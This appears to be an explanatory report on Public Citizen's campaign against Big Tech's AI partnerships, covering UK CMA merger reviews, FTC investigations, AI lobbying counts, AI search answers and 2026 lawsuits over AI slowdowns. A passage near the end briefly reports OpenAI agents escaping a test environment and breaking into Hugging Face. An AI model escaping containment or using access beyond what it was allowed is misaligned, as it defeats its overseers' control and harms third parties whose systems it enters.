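The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships under merger law, so unlike the FTC's staff, it had to decide whether each one counted as a merger. The CMA can review a deal that gives an investor "material influence" over a company's policy, which is less than outright control, or one that takes the investor from influence to control. The deal must also be large enough in the UK, which for the Anthropic reviews meant UK revenue above £70 million or a combined share of at least 25 percent in the supply of some product or service.

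Amazon's case ended first, on September 27, 2024, as Silicon Republic's *UK competition watchdog closes Amazon-Anthropic probe* reported. Anthropic was too small in the UK to meet either size test, so the CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* revealed that Anthropic had to notify Amazon first of any potential change of control, giving Amazon time to make a counteroffer. This right is relevant to the fear of a takeover because it can discourage other bidders, who know that Amazon may respond. It does not oblige Anthropic to accept Amazon's offer.

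The CMA closed Google's case on November 19, this time deciding the question of influence (*Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024). After reviewing a large volume of internal documents, it concluded that neither Google's consultation rights nor its funding, computing power and distribution gave it material influence over Anthropic. That is the best evidence against Public Citizen's argument as it applies to Google, though Google has since invested far more.

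The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* also shows how long such terms can stay hidden from regulators. Google and Anthropic first signed the side letter containing some of these terms in October 2022, but the CMA didn't learn of the rights in it until April 2024, while looking into Amazon.

The CMA's closest case was Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which it began reviewing because of Microsoft's possible role in Sam Altman's return to OpenAI. During the review, Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, which is hard to reconcile with its January 2024 statement about "partnerships between independent companies." On March 5, 2025, the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. Because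 Microsoft had not moved from influence to control, the CMA had no jurisdiction.

Timing probably helped Microsoft. The CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft had announced the main one only in January. If the CMA had judged the partnership on its exclusive 2023 terms, it might have found that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. The CMA could probably no longer act on the influence Microsoft gained in 2019, because it generally has four months after learning the key facts of a completed deal to refer it for a full investigation.

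Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said the decision did not give the partnership a "clean bill of health" on competition, according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. Critics told the BBC that political pressure on the regulator had influenced the outcome. The law firm Weil noted that the CMA was facing new legal limits on its merger powers after spending 15 months on a case it found it could not review.

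The result is mixed for Public Citizen. A regulator with access to the companies' documents confirmed that an investor can gain strong influence over an AI developer without a majority stake or a board vote, but it rejected the stronger claim that Microsoft had taken control. The ruling does not settle the question in the US, where merger law does not require control.

The CMA did treat one AI deal as a merger, Microsoft's March 2024 deal with the startup Inflection. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, and licensed its technology without buying the company, an arrangement often called a reverse acqui-hire. According to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, the CMA decided that hiring the core team and gaining access to Inflection's intellectual property together amounted to acquiring a business. It cleared the deal that September because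 Inflection had little presence in the UK.

### What have US authorities done since the report?

The FTC's most active case in this area concerns Microsoft's own market power. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency opened a broad antitrust investigation of the company at the end of the Biden administration and that Ferguson continued it as chair. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had received a demand for information, which its spokesperson called "broad, wide ranging."

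By February 2026, the FTC had also sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). Their responses could provide the kind of outside evidence the 6(b) study lacked. The FTC is mainly investigating whether Microsoft illegally monopolizes parts of the business computing market through its cloud software and AI products, including Copilot. Copilot was built on OpenAI's models, so the investigation could involve the companies' partnership. But the FTC could win a case about Microsoft's software licensing without showing that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI did any harm.

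Adshead (2026), in *The £1,100 lock-in*, describes a similar step in the UK, a CMA investigation into whether Microsoft has "strategic market status." This designation would let the regulator set rules for how the company behaves.

The FTC opened another investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, this time over AI safety incidents rather than their investors. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported in September that the agency was preparing to demand information from the two companies and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the subpoenas sought records on the incidents.

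In April 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote to Microsoft and Google asking about their deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, The Hill reported. The letters put some political pressure on the companies, but two senators acting alone cannot force them to answer.

Enforcers have recently paid more attention to reverse acqui-hires. The FTC's staff had noted several in their report, including Amazon's deal with the startup Adept and Google's with Character.AI, both in 2024. In January 2026, Ferguson announced that the agency would examine such deals. That September, the Justice Department was investigating one between Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Groq, a smaller chip company. Nvidia had licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, investigators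 wanted to know whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust review.

Public Citizen and its allies had made the same accusation about Meta's investment in Scale AI a year earlier. The FTC has not announced any action on that deal, but it usually keeps investigations confidential, so it may have investigated without saying so.

### Has anyone blocked or undone these deals?

No regulator has blocked or unwound any of the three partnerships, or Meta's deal with Scale AI. The Justice Department came closest in November 2024, when it asked a federal judge to make Google give up its stake in Anthropic. It made the request in a case about Google's monopoly in online search and did not argue that the stake itself was illegal. In March 2025, it dropped the request and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

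The companies agreed among themselves to the changes made to their terms since 2024. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI, and later most of its exclusive rights there, without an order from any regulator. Antitrust scrutiny may have contributed, especially to the loss of the seat, which came while US and UK regulators were examining the partnership. OpenAI also had a strong reason to end the exclusivity, because it needed more computing power than Microsoft was supplying.

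## Why does Weissman see AI concentration as a problem of political power as well as competition?

Regulators asked whether the AI partnerships would weaken competition. Weissman shares that concern, but he also believes that very large companies gain power over the laws meant to restrain them. He held this view long before ChatGPT. He previously edited *Multinational Monitor*, a magazine that investigated large corporations, and wrote two books with the journalist Russell Mokhiber whose subtitles include the phrases "the Attack on Democracy" and "the Destruction of Democracy." Under his leadership, Public Citizen has campaigned to overturn *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that lets corporations spend unlimited amounts on independent election advertising.

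He applied the same view to AI in May 2024, in Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations*. He said the country could either let lobbyists "write rules on AI to concentrate corporate power and wealth" or demand that officials put the public interest first. On this view, companies use their wealth to lobby for rules that protect it.

Weissman's political argument is mainly one for Congress and voters, because it would carry little weight in a US antitrust case. Since the late 1970s, courts have mostly judged mergers by their effects on prices, output, quality and innovation, so a judge would be unlikely to count political influence as a harm under section 7. Lobbying is largely immune from antitrust law, even when a company lobbies for rules that hurt its rivals, because the Supreme Court treats it as petitioning the government.

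He has since accused the Trump administration of giving the industry the rules it wants. In a Public Citizen statement, he said the administration's 2025 AI plan was "written by Big Tech." In MLex's *'Disgraceful' Trump AI policy proposal would preempt state laws, Public Citizen says*, he said the administration's proposal to override state AI laws would, with a narrow exception, "effectively mean no U.S. regulation of AI at all." These remarks describe whom the policies favor but are not evidence of who wrote them.

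Weissman's colleague J.B. Branch puts more weight on whether government can still act. In his written testimony to a House committee, *Enabling 21st Century AI*, Branch (2025) said the future of AI would depend on "whether our democratic institutions can still govern powerful technologies."

### The 2023 warning about a few giant companies

Weissman's colleagues also wrote Public Citizen's first long report on generative AI, though he gave feedback on it. *Sorry in Advance!* (Claypool and Hunt, 2023) listed ten threats, from political disinformation to environmental damage. The last was that "economic, political, and cultural power" would concentrate in the few giant companies with the resources to build and run these tools.

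The costs Claypool and Hunt cite help explain why there might be so few. Training a large model cost millions of dollars, and offering the new Bing chatbot to every user would cost Microsoft an estimated $4 billion in infrastructure. The equivalent for Google, which handles far more searches, was $9 billion. Claypool and Hunt mentioned these costs as a possible cause of delay rather than a barrier to new companies, but the costs still support the warning, and spending has since grown enormously.

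Claypool and Hunt also described how Stanford researchers had found a cheaper way to train a language model, using OpenAI's model to help train a new one based on Facebook's. If small teams can copy the leaders cheaply, the leaders' position is less secure. But the Stanford team needed two large companies' models, so its success doesn't show that a small team could have built a leading model from scratch.

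The political part of the warning got much less support. The two authors documented how people could use AI to spread misinformation, which endangers democracy however many companies make the tools. They did not explain how owning the tools would give a company political power.

### What did Weissman fear from AI answers in search?

Weissman made a more specific argument about control of information in Public Citizen's January 23, 2024 letter to the FTC, the Justice Department and four members of Congress (Public Citizen, 2024). Google was about to add its Gemini model to its search engine, and Microsoft had already put an OpenAI model into Bing. Weissman asked the agencies to investigate and issue guidelines.

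A traditional search engine sends readers to websites, which earn money from advertising or subscriptions, or gain followers for a cause. An AI search engine can combine their content into a full answer, so fewer people click through. The sites' owners then have less reason to produce the material that the search engine relies on. Weissman feared that dominant search companies would in this way "enclose and privatize the open internet." Enclosure originally meant fencing off common land for private use, and he applied the idea to information that volunteers, governments and businesses had put online.

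On December 26, 2023, Public Citizen had put three queries to both Google's Bard chatbot and Microsoft's Bing/Copilot:

- how climate change was affecting the Amazon rainforest
- an explanation of black holes
- a table of wildlife species in Serengeti National Park

Bard explained black holes without any links. Copilot took its Serengeti table directly from one website. In another test, Bing produced a table of recent volcanic activity almost identical to one on the first site it cited.

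These tests show that the tools could substitute for the pages they drew on, but not how many readers those pages lost. Three queries are also too few to show how often near-copying happened. Weissman's evidence of lost traffic came from older search features. The founder of CelebrityNetWorth.com had told Congress that visits to his site eventually fell by 80 percent after Google began displaying the site's information directly. Weissman also cited a 2022 study in which more than half of searches ended without a click. He acknowledged that many of those users were only refining their search, and an analysis in his footnotes put the actual share at about 26 percent on desktop computers and 17 percent on phones.

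He proposed two rules:

1. Regulators should treat detailed AI answers drawn from the web as a prohibited anticompetitive practice when a dominant search platform provides them.
2. At minimum, they should ban AI answers that effectively borrow from a single identifiable source, however the model produced the text.

Weissman wanted the broader rule to cover Bing as well as Google, because Microsoft was building Copilot into its widely used Microsoft 365 office software. But Bing had only a small share of searches, so "dominant" describes it loosely. The rule would also have banned most of what makes AI search useful, including answers that combine many sources and link to all of them. The narrower rule fits his evidence better, because the Serengeti and volcano tables are examples of what it would forbid.

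Weissman did not think copyright lawsuits could serve the same purpose. AI answers usually blend several sources and change from day to day, and a small website may never learn that a model used its work.

In May 2024, Google began showing US users AI summaries above ordinary results. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that people clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of Google searches with a summary and 15 percent of those without one. The gap is consistent with Weissman's prediction, though some of it may reflect the kinds of questions that trigger summaries. US regulators do not appear to have adopted either of his proposed rules. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in its AI answers.

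### Does market size buy influence over AI law?

Public Citizen's main evidence on political power is a count of lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched federal lobbying disclosures from 2020 through 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers. About 90 percent of the lobbyists they flagged in 2025 had mentioned AI itself. They counted both individual lobbyists and lobbyist-client pairs, so one lobbyist working for five companies counted as five pairs.

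| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People lobbying on AI issues | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% |
| Lobbyist–client pairs | 1,672 | 6,110 |
| Clients | 304 | 1,024 |
| People lobbying on data centers | 68 | 406 |

Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairs in 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, had 44, one fewer than Google.

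The definition is so broad that a lobbyist who spent the year on hospital payments and mentioned AI once counts the same as one who worked only on AI. Some of the growth since 2022 must reflect how many industries began using AI after ChatGPT appeared. The totals are also hard to compare with Public Citizen's earlier ones. Its May 2024 release announced more than 3,400 lobbyists for 2023, but the new report counts 2,210 people for that year. The earlier figure was probably a count of pairs, of which the new report counts 3,555.

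The numbers are good evidence that businesses have far more lobbyists working on AI than unions, universities and advocacy groups do, but weaker evidence about Big Tech. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google account for 211 of the 6,110 pairs, about 3.5 percent, and software companies as a whole make up only 29 percent of the corporate total. The four companies also lobby through trade groups, so their real share is larger. Still, a market with many smaller AI companies might have just as many corporate lobbyists.

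Lobbying spending fits Weissman's argument better than the number of lobbyists does. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

Tanglis and O'Grady go further and write that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." Their data don't establish this. Congress also passed no major AI regulation from 2020 to 2022, when AI lobbying was flat. The industry has also lost in Congress, where Senator Ted Cruz failed in 2025 to pass a measure to stop states from regulating AI, which several Big Tech companies had reportedly supported. President Trump then attempted something similar by executive order, so the companies may have needed only one sympathetic official. To test the claim,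 Public Citizen would have to follow particular bills and show what changed after companies lobbied on them.

### Do AI companies fight the safeguards they ask for?

Public Citizen made stronger accusations in 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a letter to Congress, Public Citizen called the break-in "a historic inflection point" and asked for an investigation.

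By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies had signed a public letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. They asked for more government investment and cooperation to protect hospitals, water systems and other infrastructure. In Public Citizen's response, *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, Branch accused the companies of asking for help with dangers they had created "while spending millions for their lobbyists" to weaken or block safeguards. He said that a threat serious enough to need urgent government action also required binding rules on the companies.

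That last point is hard to rebut. The charge of hypocrisy is weaker, because Branch did not name a bill the signers had opposed, and lobbying totals don't show which side a lobbyist took. The companies also differ. Anthropic, for example, endorsed California's AI safety law in 2025.

In September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety, Branch said in Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* that calls for companies to pause or slow down voluntarily "are not enough." He complained that the US had no federal safety standards for AI companies and no agency able to investigate serious incidents.

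### Would more competition make AI development less careful?

Public Citizen wants to reduce Big Tech's control over AI and to have developers slow down. These aims may conflict, because a company with ten rivals may lose customers and investors if it delays a release, while one with no close rival would lose little.

Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from Public Citizen. Claypool and Hunt wrote that Big Tech companies had long been developing tools like ChatGPT, but a series of mishaps may have convinced the companies not to release them widely. Then OpenAI, "a comparatively small company" with Microsoft's backing, released ChatGPT, and the larger companies rushed to catch up. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw its video app Sora 2, complaining that the company had released it hastily to get ahead of competitors.

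But the ChatGPT episode doesn't show that blocking Big Tech's investments would have sped up the race. Without such deals, there might have been more independent developers, or fewer. The objection is stronger against measures that would help new companies enter, such as cheaper access to computing power. Having few competitors also doesn't guarantee caution, since the companies now racing are among the largest in the world.

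On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court over the pace of AI development, together with the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The groups want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

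They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. Despite its name, plaintiffs using that law do not have to prove harm to competition, because it covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
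- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

None of the five is about investments or market power. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the three investors that Public Citizen's antitrust campaign focuses on, are not defendants, so they could keep developing their own models during a freeze.

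Much of the opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly." These warnings help show that executives knew of the danger, but the groups suing must still prove that particular practices broke the law. The groups say they have the right to sue because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in a 2023 case. Reporters had found no ruling by the day after the groups filed the complaint.

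Weissman again explained his concern in terms of who gets to decide. In a Public Citizen email reposted by Sommer (2026), "Robert," evidently Weissman, says the public should not tolerate executives' "unhinged risk-taking at the public's expense."

Two months earlier, four consumers had sued for nearly the opposite reason. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The consumers, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, argue that their subscriptions are less valuable because rivals agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing.

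The consumers' case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found that their complaint used only executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. OpenAI's policy chief had confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Public statements make it easy to prove that the companies discussed a slowdown, but the consumers still have to show that the companies made an agreement and that it harmed competition.

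The two lawsuits do not contradict each other legally. Public Citizen and its allies want a judge to order a halt, while the consumers object to companies arranging a slowdown privately. The consumers don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't oppose the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But having more independent developers would still make a slowdown harder in practice, because more companies would have to hold back at the same time, and antitrust law may stop them from agreeing to do so.

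AI companies have asked for a broad exemption from antitrust liability during a coordinated slowdown, and officials are suspicious. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," meaning that it would make it harder for rivals to catch up (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that sought regulation and an exemption together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

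Public Citizen does not appear to have taken a position on the September slowdown, the exemption or the *Buist* lawsuit. Branch's remark that voluntary pauses "are not enough" came before Amodei's essay. Public Citizen has published a list of demands that includes both mandatory independent audits and stronger antitrust enforcement against corporate control of generative AI, but it does not appear to have said what it would want if more competition made developers less careful.
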